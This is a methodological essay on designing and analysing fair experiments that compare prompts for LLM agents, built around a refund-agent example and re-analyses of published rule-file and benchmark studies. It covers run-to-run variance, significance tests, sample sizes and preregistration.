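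Rounding can change which token a model picks when two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. The researchers tested four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Across these combinations, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on a short set of competition problems and 1.04 points on a set of 500 maths problems. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all of this variation.

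*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding can also change the text at higher temperatures, mainly through tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that some serving software has begun to adopt calculations whose results don't depend on batch size, but an experimenter who uses a hosted model usually can't choose how the host does its arithmetic.

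The agent's surroundings can also change between runs. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) lists timeouts, rate limits, partial responses and changes in data format. If the courier's tracking service times out, for example, the refund agent may have to decide without the delivery date. Such failures are random noise if they affect both arms equally often, but they become a confound if the experimenter runs all the rule agents on Monday and all the context agents during an outage on Tuesday. It is therefore better to alternate the arms.

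These small differences matter more for agents than for single answers, because each choice becomes part of what the agent reads next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs at temperature zero on a bug in Django, a tool for building websites. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and later put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

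Differences between runs can reverse a ranking. On one office task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 and then 0.70. With only one run of each, either model could have looked far better. The problem probably gets worse as tasks get longer. Across 23,392 episodes, *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability fell faster than linearly as tasks became more complex.

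### Fixed seeds and temperature zero

Fixing the random seed makes the software repeat the same draws, which can hide the variation between runs without removing it. Suppose the refund agent pays for a certain late parcel in 60% of runs, and seed 42 happens to produce a payment. Twenty runs with seed 42 could then all produce payments, and the experimenter would see a perfect score. Without the fixed seed, the agent would still fail to pay customers in about 40% of such cases.

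Using the same seed in both arms doesn't make them comparable. The two prompts give the model different probabilities, so the same random numbers select different words. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls fixed seeds and low temperatures "brittle" because they work only on the same model. Yuan and colleagues found that even with the same model, prompt and seed, the output can change with the hardware.

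Lowering the temperature can also increase the variance that repeated runs cannot remove. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) illustrates this with true-or-false questions. Suppose the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance of a single score is then 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from the randomness of each answer. Repeated runs can average away the 1/6. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so the whole 1/4 comes from differences between questions and repetition removes none of it.

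Temperature can also change what an agent is capable of. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models in two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools. They ran each combination on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times at the recommended temperature and ten times at zero, for a total of 60,000 runs. The table gives the average share of tasks solved and the standard deviation across the ten rounds (one run of every task per round).

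| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

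Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation in any of the six agents, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 to 15 points. It did make pairs of runs diverge later. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median point of divergence moved from the 5th token to the 56th, which is still near the start of a run.

Within each configuration, the best and worst rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, but results on individual tasks varied much more. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% every time, so it would solve more than a third of tasks in some attempts and fail them in others. *SWE-agent* (2024) reported the same pattern with GPT-4. Six rounds scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, yet the agent solved 32.7% of tasks at least once. Most of this variation averages out over 500 tasks, but it won't in an experiment with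 a few dozen late parcels.

### When noise becomes bias

If an experimenter runs each case once and reports the result whatever it shows, the estimate is noisy but unbiased, because chance is as likely to favour the rule-based prompt as the context-rich one.

A single run stops being a fair comparison once its result affects what the experimenter does next. This can happen innocently. Suppose the two prompts are equally good, but the experimenter expects the context-rich one to win. They accept a win, but after a loss they suspect a server problem, run the comparison again and report the new result. The context-rich prompt will then win the reported comparison three times in four.

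Stopping an experiment as soon as the result is significant also makes false positives more likely. Someone who tests for significance after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, will find a difference between identical prompts about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Experimenters can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting all of them, including any repeated because of a fault.

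### A baseline that moved by ten points

The gain that Zhang and colleagues report from rule files depends heavily on which run serves as the baseline. Without rules, their coding agent solved 50.0% of 58 tasks in the first experiment and 60.3% of the same tasks in the second. The headline gain of 13.8 points, for both random and curated rule files, uses the lower figure. If the higher figure were the baseline, the gain would be 3.4 points, or two tasks.

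Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the gap and attribute part of it to chance. They also state that the 60.3% is an average over three seeds, which would make it the more reliable figure, but it appears to come from a single round without rules. The second experiment tested seven rule counts, from 0 to 50. Three seeds for each would make 21 conditions, but they report 19 conditions and 1,102 runs, which is 19 × 58. Six rule counts with three seeds each, plus one round without rules, gives 19. Running the condition without rules only once would make sense, because the seeds determined which rules the agent received.

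The second baseline was probably a single round too, and the percentages are consistent with this. A score of 60.3% is 35 of 58 tasks, which one round could produce. The 66.7% for 50 rules isn't a whole number of tasks out of 58, but it is 116 out of 174, as expected from three rounds. This isn't proof, but the raw results could settle the question.

How surprising is a gap of 10.3 points between two such rounds? If every task has the same chance p of success, and all runs are independent, then:

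- Standard deviation of one round = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.25/58) ≈ 6.6 points, for p = 0.5 and n = 58.
- Standard deviation of the difference between two rounds = √2 × 6.6 ≈ 9.3 points.

The gap is therefore about as large as chance would produce. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to see how large a difference arises when nothing has changed. The two baselines amount to an accidental null test, and they differed by three-quarters of the headline gain.

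It would be unfair to use the higher baseline just because it makes the gain disappear. Pooling both rounds gives a baseline of 55.2% and a gain of 8.6 points. If the second round's baseline is an average of three, the pooled baseline is 57.8% and the gain is 6.0 points. Pooling assumes that the hosted model did not change between the experiments.

The shared baseline also makes it less impressive that all seven rule files beat having no rules. If rules made no difference, each of the eight conditions would be equally likely to come last, so the baseline would come last about one time in eight, rather than the one in 128 expected if the seven comparisons were independent.

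On the 35 tasks Zhang and colleagues used to test their 18 hand-written rules, however, the agent did better without the rules. It solved 65.7% of the tasks with all 18 rules, and between 68.6% and 74.3% in five rounds without rules. This difference is also small enough to be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that having rules helps.

### McNemar's test

Both arms attempted the same 58 tasks, so the analysis should compare them task by task. For the random rule files, the published counts give this table:

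| | Solved without rules | Failed without rules |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with random rules | 25 | 12 |
| Failed with random rules | 4 | 17 |

McNemar's test uses only the 16 tasks with different outcomes, because the 25 tasks that the agent solved both times and the 17 that it failed both times don't help determine which arm is better. If the rules make no difference, each of the 16 is equally likely to have been solved in either arm, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 is 0.077.

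The curated rules had the same net gain of eight tasks, but with 14 gained and 6 lost (p = 0.115). More tasks changed in each direction, so the same net gain is easier to explain by chance. At least six tasks must differ before the test can give a p-value below 0.05.

Comparing results task by task, or pairing, removes the noise that comes from some tasks being harder than others, but not the randomness of each run. Wang estimates how much pairing and averaging over many answers help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With separate averages and one answer per problem, two typical models must differ by 11 points to reach p = 0.05. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

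McNemar's test in its usual form takes one run per task in each arm. When there are several, it is wrong to enter them all as if they came from different tasks, because ten runs of one late parcel mostly reveal how the agent treats that parcel. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that this makes the standard error too small. Miller's method is to average the runs of each task within each arm, take the difference dᵢ for each task i, and calculate:

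Standard error = √(variance of dᵢ / number of tasks)

If tasks come in groups, such as ten versions of one parcel, the standard error calculation should treat each group as a unit. Miller found that ignoring such groups on one reading-comprehension test made the standard error three times too small.

### How many runs are enough

Bjarnason and colleagues give a formula for the number of rounds needed in each arm. With σ for the standard deviation of one round and Δ for the effect to detect, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of finding the effect if:

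n ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

On all 500 tasks, where the median σ is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point effect takes 9 rounds per arm and detecting a 1-point effect takes 36. On the 58 tasks of Zhang and colleagues, σ is about 6.6 points, because they deliberately chose tasks with uncertain outcomes, where runs vary most. Detecting a 5-point effect on those tasks takes about 27 rounds per arm, or 3,132 runs for two arms. Zhang and colleagues made more than 5,000 runs for about $2,000, so a reliable answer to one question was within their budget.

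The figure of 27 assumes that every task has a pass chance near one half in both arms, that all runs are independent, and that only these 58 tasks matter. The first assumption is somewhat pessimistic. If it held exactly, an average of 29 tasks would change outcome between two rounds, but the average in the seven comparisons with the baseline was 22.4. The lower average implies a standard deviation of about 8.2 points for the difference between two rounds, instead of 9.3, and about 21 rounds per arm instead of 27.

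The assumption about the tasks is more optimistic. To say something about tasks in general, the experimenter must also allow for a prompt that helps on some tasks and harms on others. Miller's formula for the number of tasks includes this:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / Δ²

Here ω² is the variance of the true effect between tasks, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of single runs in the two arms, and K is the number of runs per task in each arm. Suppose the effect of the refund prompt has a standard deviation of 20 points between cases, and single runs have a variance of 0.25. Even with unlimited runs per case, the experimenter would need at least 126 cases to detect an average effect of 5 points.

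The formula also shows that one run per case can be a good design when there are plenty of cases. With these invented numbers, about 1,700 cases run once in each arm would be enough, or about 3,400 runs in total. Running each case five times in each arm would take only 440 cases, but 4,400 runs. So if new cases are cheap, extra money is better spent on them than on repeats. But genuinely different late parcels are hard to invent, and a few repeats are still needed to measure how much the agent varies between runs. Rabanser and colleagues used five runs per task for this purpose.

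### Choosing tasks from pilot runs

Experimenters often run a pilot to find cases that are neither too easy nor too hard. Choosing cases this way can create a false effect through regression to the mean, where extreme results tend to be less extreme when measured again.

Suppose the rule agent has a 60% chance of handling each of 100 late parcels acceptably, and in the pilot it fails on 40. The experimenter gives these 40 "hard" parcels to the context agent, which handles 24 of them acceptably. This doesn't show that the explanation helped, because the rule agent's failures were bad luck and it would also have handled about 24 on a second try. To control for this, the experimenter can run both arms afresh on the chosen cases and leave the pilot runs out of the comparison.

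For their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured a new baseline after choosing the 58 tasks that the agent had solved once or twice in three pilot runs, so the selection doesn't favour either arm. But it may make the tasks look more evenly balanced than they are. Zhang and colleagues describe the tasks as having pass rates of 30–70%, but a task that the agent solves 90% of the time still has a 27% chance of being solved only once or twice in three runs. Since far more tasks in the benchmark were always solved than never solved, the 58 probably include quite a few easy ones that the agent happened to fail in the pilot. That would be a modest reason to think the 60.3% baseline is more typical than the 50.0% one.

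Selection matters more in Zhang and colleagues' test of single rules on 17 tasks that the agent normally solves. When they reran these tasks without rules, the agent solved only 15. Of the 18 rules, 14 "broke" at least two tasks, and the three worst broke four each. But if each task had a 2 in 17 chance of failing, 18 runs of the full set without rules would be expected to include 11 with at least two failures, and two or three with at least four. Zhang and colleagues rightly call this evidence suggestive, though it may be weaker than that.

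### Many comparisons

The more comparisons an experiment includes, the more likely it is that one will look significant by chance. With 18 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. (It is lower for McNemar's test on few tasks, which often can't reach significance.)

Zhang and colleagues made 18 comparisons when they removed their rules one at a time. Only the result for the ban on unrelated refactoring was significant before correction, with p = 0.016. Holm's method, one of the corrections in *evalci*, compares the smallest of 18 p-values with 0.05/18, or about 0.003, so this result is not significant after correction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on the pattern that prohibitions helped and directives hurt.

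The pattern has the same weakness, because it depends on which rules moved the score by more than 5 points. The reported total of 1,688 runs for this group of experiments exactly matches one run per task in every condition, so each rule's effect is the difference between two single rounds. For each of the seven rules above the threshold, the p-value implies that between 6 and 11 of the 35 tasks changed outcome. The standard deviation of such a difference is 7 to 9.5 points, well above the 5-point threshold.

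The same caution applies to the claim that performance varied mainly with which rules the agent received. With a single rule, scores differed by up to 17 points between seeds. But each seed was also a separate round, and three rounds with an identical prompt would typically spread over about 11 points on these tasks. Separating the effect of the rules from the variation between rounds would have required running each selection of rules more than once.

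A correction must cover every comparison the experimenter made. *evalci* applies it to all pairs, so users can't limit it to the pairs they want to report. The refund experiment could easily produce dozens of comparisons from its models, wordings and instruction orders. Before the first run, the experimenter should name one main comparison, such as the average difference between information-matched rule and context prompts on late parcels, and treat the rest as exploratory.

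## An experiment that controls for all of these

The refund experiment can combine these controls in one design with six arms. In every arm, the agent has the same tools and the same opening lines: "You handle refund requests for the shop. You may pay, refuse or ask a supervisor." All the agents therefore have the same stated authority, which makes it harder for an explanation to win just by implying permission. Only the text after the opening varies:

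| Arm | Text after the opening |
|---|---|
| No instructions | None |
| Filler | 36 words about the history of postage stamps |
| Rules | No refunds after 30 days; send refunds above $200 to a supervisor. |
| Rules with facts | No refunds after 30 days. Supplier credit expires then, and the shop bears any later loss. Charge the cost of late deliveries to the shop. Send refunds above $200 to a supervisor for a fraud check. |
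| Context | We end refunds after 30 days because supplier credit expires then and the shop bears any later loss. The shop covers the cost when it delivers late. Supervisors see refunds above $200 to check for fraud. |
| Context without the deciding fact | The same, but with "The shop chooses the paper when it wraps gifts" in place of the sentence about late deliveries |

The "rules with facts" and "context" prompts contain the same information and are both 36 words long. The context prompt mainly adds the word "because", which connects the 30-day limit to the supplier credit.

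The test cases are 60 late parcels that differ in product, price and length of delay. Suppose agents handle them acceptably in 35% of runs with no instructions, 34% with filler, 42% with rules, 66% with rules and facts, 74% with context, and 53% with context that lacks the deciding fact. These invented rates give six useful comparisons:

| Comparison | Difference | What it estimates | Rival explanation it tests |
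|---|---|---|---|
| Filler − no instructions | −1 point | Effect of extra text | Any text of this length would help |
| Rules − no instructions | +7 | Effect of ordinary rules | The model does just as well unaided |
| Rules with facts − rules | +24 | Effect of the facts when stated as rules | Missing facts don't matter |
| Context − rules with facts | +8 | Effect of form | Context wins only because it contains more facts |
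| Context − context without the deciding fact | +21 | Use of the deciding fact | Explanations just make agents lenient |
| Context − rules | +32 | Effect of switching prompts | None, because everything changes at once |

An owner who switched from the short rules to the context prompt would gain 32 points, but 24 of those would come from facts that also work when written as rules. If the context agent had scored 72% without the sentence about late deliveries, it would have been paying for late parcels without using the fact that justifies it.

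The table doesn't compare the context prompt without the deciding fact to the short rules. The context prompt scores 11 points higher, but this isn't an effect of form, because it still explains the supplier credit and the short rules don't.

### Crossing the arms with wordings, orders and models

Six people each receive the list of facts and write one prompt for each of the four arms with instructions, without seeing the test cases. They have the same development cases and the same number of trial runs for every arm. The experimenter also prepares six filler passages, then runs every arm on four models, each from a different developer. With one run for each combination of model, wording and test case, that is 4 × 6 × 60 = 1,440 runs per arm. The arm with no instructions has no wordings to vary, so the experimenter runs it six times on each case and model. The total for all six arms is 8,640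 runs.

Counterbalancing needn't add to this. The instructions, the order records and the customer's request can appear in three different sequences, with each writer's prompts using each sequence for 20 of the 60 parcels. As long as each pairing of parcel and writer keeps the same sequence in every arm, position can't give any arm an advantage.

Some recent experiments have used parts of this design. *AfriSyCo* (2026) tested how models respond when they correctly answer a question in an African language and a follow-up message then gives a false answer. It tested every combination of two features of the message in each of three families of wording chosen in advance, and averaged the results over 1,415 observations. According to the paper, the margin of error doesn't cover wordings outside those three families.

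*Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) controlled for length in a similar way. It mainly compared two ways of giving a DeepSeek model a role, and it tested each with both long and short prompts.

### How precise the estimate would be

The main comparison is between the context prompt and the rules with facts. The variance of the estimated difference is approximately:

V = M/m + 2W/k + C/n + 2E/(mknr)

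Here m is the number of models, k the number of wordings per arm, n the number of cases and r the number of runs for each combination. M and C are the variances of the effect across models and across cases, W is the variance between wordings of the same kind of prompt, and E is the variance between runs. W and E are doubled because each arm has its own wordings and runs. C is not doubled because both arms use the same cases and it is already the variance of a difference.

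Take invented standard deviations of 6 points for M, 4 for W, 30 for C and 45 for E, which make the variances 36, 16, 900 and 2,025. (The figure for E is realistic for an agent that handles a parcel acceptably about 70% of the time, since √(0.7 × 0.3) is about 0.46.) With 60 cases, three designs compare as follows:

| Design | Runs per arm | M/m | 2W/k | C/n | 2E/(mknr) | V | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
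| One model, one wording, one run | 60 | 36 | 32 | 15 | 67.5 | 150.5 | 12.3 points |
| One model, one wording, 20 runs | 1,200 | 36 | 32 | 15 | 3.4 | 86.4 | 9.3 points |
| Four models, six wordings, one run | 1,440 | 9 | 5.3 | 15 | 2.8 | 32.1 | 5.7 points |

Twenty runs remove nearly all the noise between runs, but the other three variance terms still add up to 83, so even with unlimited runs the standard error could not fall below √83, or 9.1 points. Spreading a similar number of runs over four models and six wordings reduces the standard error to 5.7 points. Repeating runs can't replace varying the models and wordings, because every repeat uses the same model and the same two texts.

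In the design with 20 runs, an analyst who counted only the variation between runs would report a standard error of √3.4, or 1.8 points, about a fifth of the correct figure.

Repeated runs help much more when an owner is choosing between two finished prompts on one model. The standard error then no longer includes the terms for models and wordings, and 20 runs reduce it from 9.1 points to 4.3.

The formula leaves out interactions, such as a wording that fails on only one model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* has a longer formula that includes them. It also divides each variance by the number of levels the experiment averages over.

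Measurements on real models support the general lesson, although the size of each term varies. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed or failed all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited runs would therefore have narrowed the confidence interval for a model's score by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. The models gave single answers at a low temperature. Agents that take many steps probably vary more from run to run, so repeats should help them more.

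Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, compared using more wordings of a message with running each wording more times. They gave language models customer profiles and asked whether they would buy a product after reading a customer's message about it. To test whether these simulated shoppers preferred sneakers or boots, they used several wordings of each message. With the same number of calls to Qwen3-32B, 20 wordings run five times each detected a preference 90% of the time, compared with 29% for five wordings run 20 times each. The preference also depended on the model, as an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model preferred sneakers while a Qwen model of the same size preferred boots.

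### Analysing the results

The analysis has to allow for every source of variation in the formula. One way is a mixed-effects model, which estimates an average effect together with how much that effect varies. For the main comparison, let "context" be 1 in the context arm and 0 in the arm with rules and facts. The model is:

log-odds of an acceptable action = baseline + model + writer + case + (β + b_model + b_writer + b_case) × context

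The terms outside the brackets, called intercepts, allow some parcels to be harder than others, some writers to be better and some models to be more capable. β is the average effect of the context prompt. The b terms, called slopes, allow that effect to differ between models, writers and parcels. The software estimates the effect in log-odds, so the experimenter should convert it into percentage points for readers.

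Leaving out the slopes usually makes the standard error too small. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) provides code for a model with intercepts only, and advises researchers to consider adding slopes when the same items appear in several conditions. In the refund experiment, every parcel appears in every arm, so the model should include slopes from the start. McMillan used intercepts for runs and coding tasks but no slopes. His analysis therefore allowed some tasks to have lower compliance than others, but assumed that moving an instruction had the same effect on all of them.

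Four models are too few to estimate reliably how much an effect varies among models in general. The experimenter could treat them as four fixed choices, report the effect on each, and limit the conclusion to those four. The M/m term then disappears, and the standard error in the example falls from 5.7 to 4.8 points.

The alternative is a bootstrap. The experimenter draws 60 parcels at random from the original 60, allowing repeats, and does the same with the six writers and the four models. Each selected combination keeps its results from both arms. The experimenter calculates the difference between the arms, repeats the procedure several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval. Resampling individual runs would make the interval too narrow. When Zhou and colleagues pooled runs, the intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for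 conclusions about new problems. The bootstrap also works poorly when there are few items to resample, and with four models it understates the variance between models by about a quarter.

Helm and Priebe recommend a third method, a permutation test, which suits a small group of writers. It starts with the difference between each writer's two prompts, averaged over models and parcels. If form has no effect, each of these six differences is equally likely to be positive or negative. The experimenter tries all 64 combinations of signs and counts how many give an average at least as far from zero as the real one. The smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 3.1%, with six writers and 6.3% with five, so five writers are too few to reach the 5% level.

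Their results show that ordinary tests can report differences that don't exist. They divided 50 messages about buying sneakers into two halves and compared the halves, so there was no real difference between them. With 50 simulated shoppers, a standard sign test reported a difference more than half the time on most of the ten models, because a wording that persuaded one shopper tended to persuade the others. The permutation test's error rate stayed close to 5%. However, their statistical model assumes that switching messages has the same effect on every shopper. The effect of an explanation may differ from parcel to parcel, so the refund experiment also needs one of the other two methods.

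### Preregistration

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, illustrates the need for it by simulating anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned earlier to pull later estimates towards it. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, which differed in the model, the system prompt, the treatment of outliers and other reasonable choices. Depending on the version, a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

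The plan for the refund experiment should include the exact text of every prompt, the exact version and settings of every model, the main comparison, and a list of all the wordings and models that the experimenter will report. Vaccaro points out that three models chosen in advance provide much stronger evidence than three selected from six because they gave the desired result.

Researchers using her template also report how many prompts and models they tried in development. Otherwise, someone could test 15 explanations, register the best one and present the result as a first attempt. A researcher could still lie about this, but a public record makes lying riskier.

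Some decisions have to wait for pilot results, but the plan can include rules for making them, such as "If agents with no instructions handle more than 90% of pilot parcels acceptably, we will use the harder set." The plan also needs a rule for runs without a clear outcome. In McMillan's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 asked a clarifying question instead of writing code in 38 of 150 sessions. A refund agent might likewise ask the customer for a photograph and stop. An experimenter who can exclude such runs after seeing the results could easily exclude the ones that hurt the favoured prompt. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) avoids this by counting every answer in the denominator, including answers its software couldn't read.

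Departures from the plan are acceptable if the experimenter discloses them. Ye registered one model as the main one, but dropped it after a 50-task trial suggested it was no more capable than a cheaper model. He replaced it with GPT-5.6 Sol, later added Claude Sonnet 5, and labelled every comparison involving either model as exploratory.

Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that such experiments need it more, because researchers can try many versions and report only one. Her reply seems right, but preregistration only limits the choices researchers make after seeing results. A preregistered comparison between 12 words of rules and 36 words of explanation would still be confounded.

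### Graders who can't see the arm

Even when a script reads the agent's action from the records, someone has to decide which actions are acceptable for each parcel. They should decide this before the first run and without seeing the prompts. A person who has just read that the shop covers late deliveries may judge a refusal more harshly.

The grading script can also favour one arm. Ye's first script was stricter than the benchmark's official one, and in a 12-task pilot it gave the data contract a significant advantage that the official rules did not support. Ye later submitted two arms run on GLM-5.3 Flash to the benchmark, which graded them against answers he could not see. The contract arm scored 51.9% on the hard tasks and the manual arm 18.8%. Outside grading like this is much more convincing than a script written by someone who hopes for a particular result.

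Human or model graders should receive the agent's replies in random order, without the prompt. This may not completely hide which arm each reply came from, because a context agent might mention supplier credit to the customer. The experimenter can ask the graders to guess the arm for each reply. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the grading wasn't blind.

Using more parcels won't correct a grader's bias toward one kind of prompt. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives this result for benchmarks graded by models, where adding graders reduces the variance from graders favouring particular systems but adding test items does not. This variance can be large. In one set of safety ratings analysed in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines*, the choice of grading model accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%.

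### Anticipated and unanticipated cases

Each late-parcel case also needs a matching case in which the parcel arrived on time and the customer makes a change-of-mind request on day 36, which the agent should refuse. Suppose the agents with rules and facts handle 94% of these matching cases acceptably, and the context agents handle 90%.

The experimenter should report these results separately from those for late parcels, because a combined average depends on an arbitrary mix of the two. With equal numbers of both, the context prompt scores 82% and the rule prompt 80%. If only 2% of the shop's real requests concern late parcels, the context prompt scores 89.7% and the rule prompt 93.4%. The context prompt scores higher only if more than a third of requests concern late parcels. The owner might still prefer it when fewer do, since refusing a customer whose parcel the shop delivered late could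 do more damage than paying one who changed their mind.

Late parcels are also only one kind of unanticipated case. To support a claim about unanticipated cases in general, the experimenter would need to test many kinds, such as damaged goods, duplicate orders and recalled products, and the analysis should treat cases of the same kind as a group.

### What the controls cost

Matched prompts may not resemble anything an owner would write. Few people would tell an agent to "charge the cost of late deliveries to the shop" without saying what this means for refunds. The result for matched prompts may therefore not carry over to ordinary ones, so the design keeps the short rules, and the writers should be people who run shops or write prompts for a living.

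Controls can also remove part of the effect under study. For example, the sentence on authority in the shared opening removes any benefit an explanation gets from implying that the agent has discretion. The experimenter could measure that benefit by running both matched prompts again without that sentence.

With the twins, the full experiment has 17,280 runs. It would cost about $6,900 at the roughly $0.40 per run that Zhang and colleagues paid for their coding agent. Running every combination in all three orders would triple both the number of runs and the cost.

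Even then, the result might be inconclusive. With a standard error of 5.7 points, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of 16 points or more. An estimated form effect of 8 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 19. Reliably detecting an 8-point effect would take about 12 models, 16 writers and 400 late parcels. The 24-point effect of the missing facts would be much easier to detect.

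Most of the benefit of crossing comes from the first few levels. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* compared designs for the same safety ratings. Three prompts and three graders reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single prompt and grader. Five prompts, three graders and eight repeats reduced it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the cost.

### A design for a small budget

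A team with less money should cut the number of combinations before it cuts the number of models or writers. McMillan did something similar with his four factors, testing 24 conditions instead of the 120 that a full crossing would have needed. As a result, the design could not estimate how all four factors interact.

The small refund experiment has three arms: rules, rules with facts, and context. It keeps the 60 late parcels, the six writers and the four models, but runs each parcel only once per model in each arm. The writers rotate, so a parcel might have the first writer's prompts on one model and the second writer's on the next. For a given parcel and model, all three arms use the same writer. The instructions always come first.

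This takes 240 runs per arm, or 720 in total, which would cost about $290 at the same price. In the formula, 240 replaces mknr, so V = 9 + 5.3 + 15 + 16.9 = 46.2 and the standard error is 6.8 points. This is about a point larger than with the full crossing, which takes six times as many runs per arm, and smaller than the 9.3 points from 1,200 runs per arm with one model and one wording.

Four runs per parcel in each arm may even be the best use of the money. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs from the cost of a new problem and the cost of a run. Applied to a difference between two arms, their method gives:

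runs per case in each arm = √(E × cost of a case / (C × cost of a run)) = 1.5 × √(cost of a case / cost of a run)

This equals four when inventing a new parcel costs as much as about seven runs, and it falls as parcels get cheaper.

A few pilot runs without instructions would show whether the models have room to improve, and 20 of the on-time twins would reveal a large increase in leniency for another 240 runs. But the small experiment can't support several claims that the full one could at least test:

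- It can't establish that the context agent uses the fact about late deliveries, because no arm removes that fact.
- It can't measure how much any text of the same length would help, because it has no filler arm.
- It can't show that the result holds when the instructions come after the request.
- It can't say which model or writer benefits most from explanations, because each combination has only ten parcels.
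- It can't show how reliably an agent handles one particular parcel. When Ye ran one arm again with almost no changes, 94 of 401 verdicts flipped, although overall accuracy moved only from 57.9% to 60.3%.

The experiment also cannot show that form makes no difference. Its margin of error is about 13 points either way, so a result of zero would be compatible with a sizeable advantage for either prompt. Testing fewer models would make a conclusion of no difference even less safe. For example, Ye's emptied contract had no clear effect on the first two models he ran, but it clearly helped the next two.
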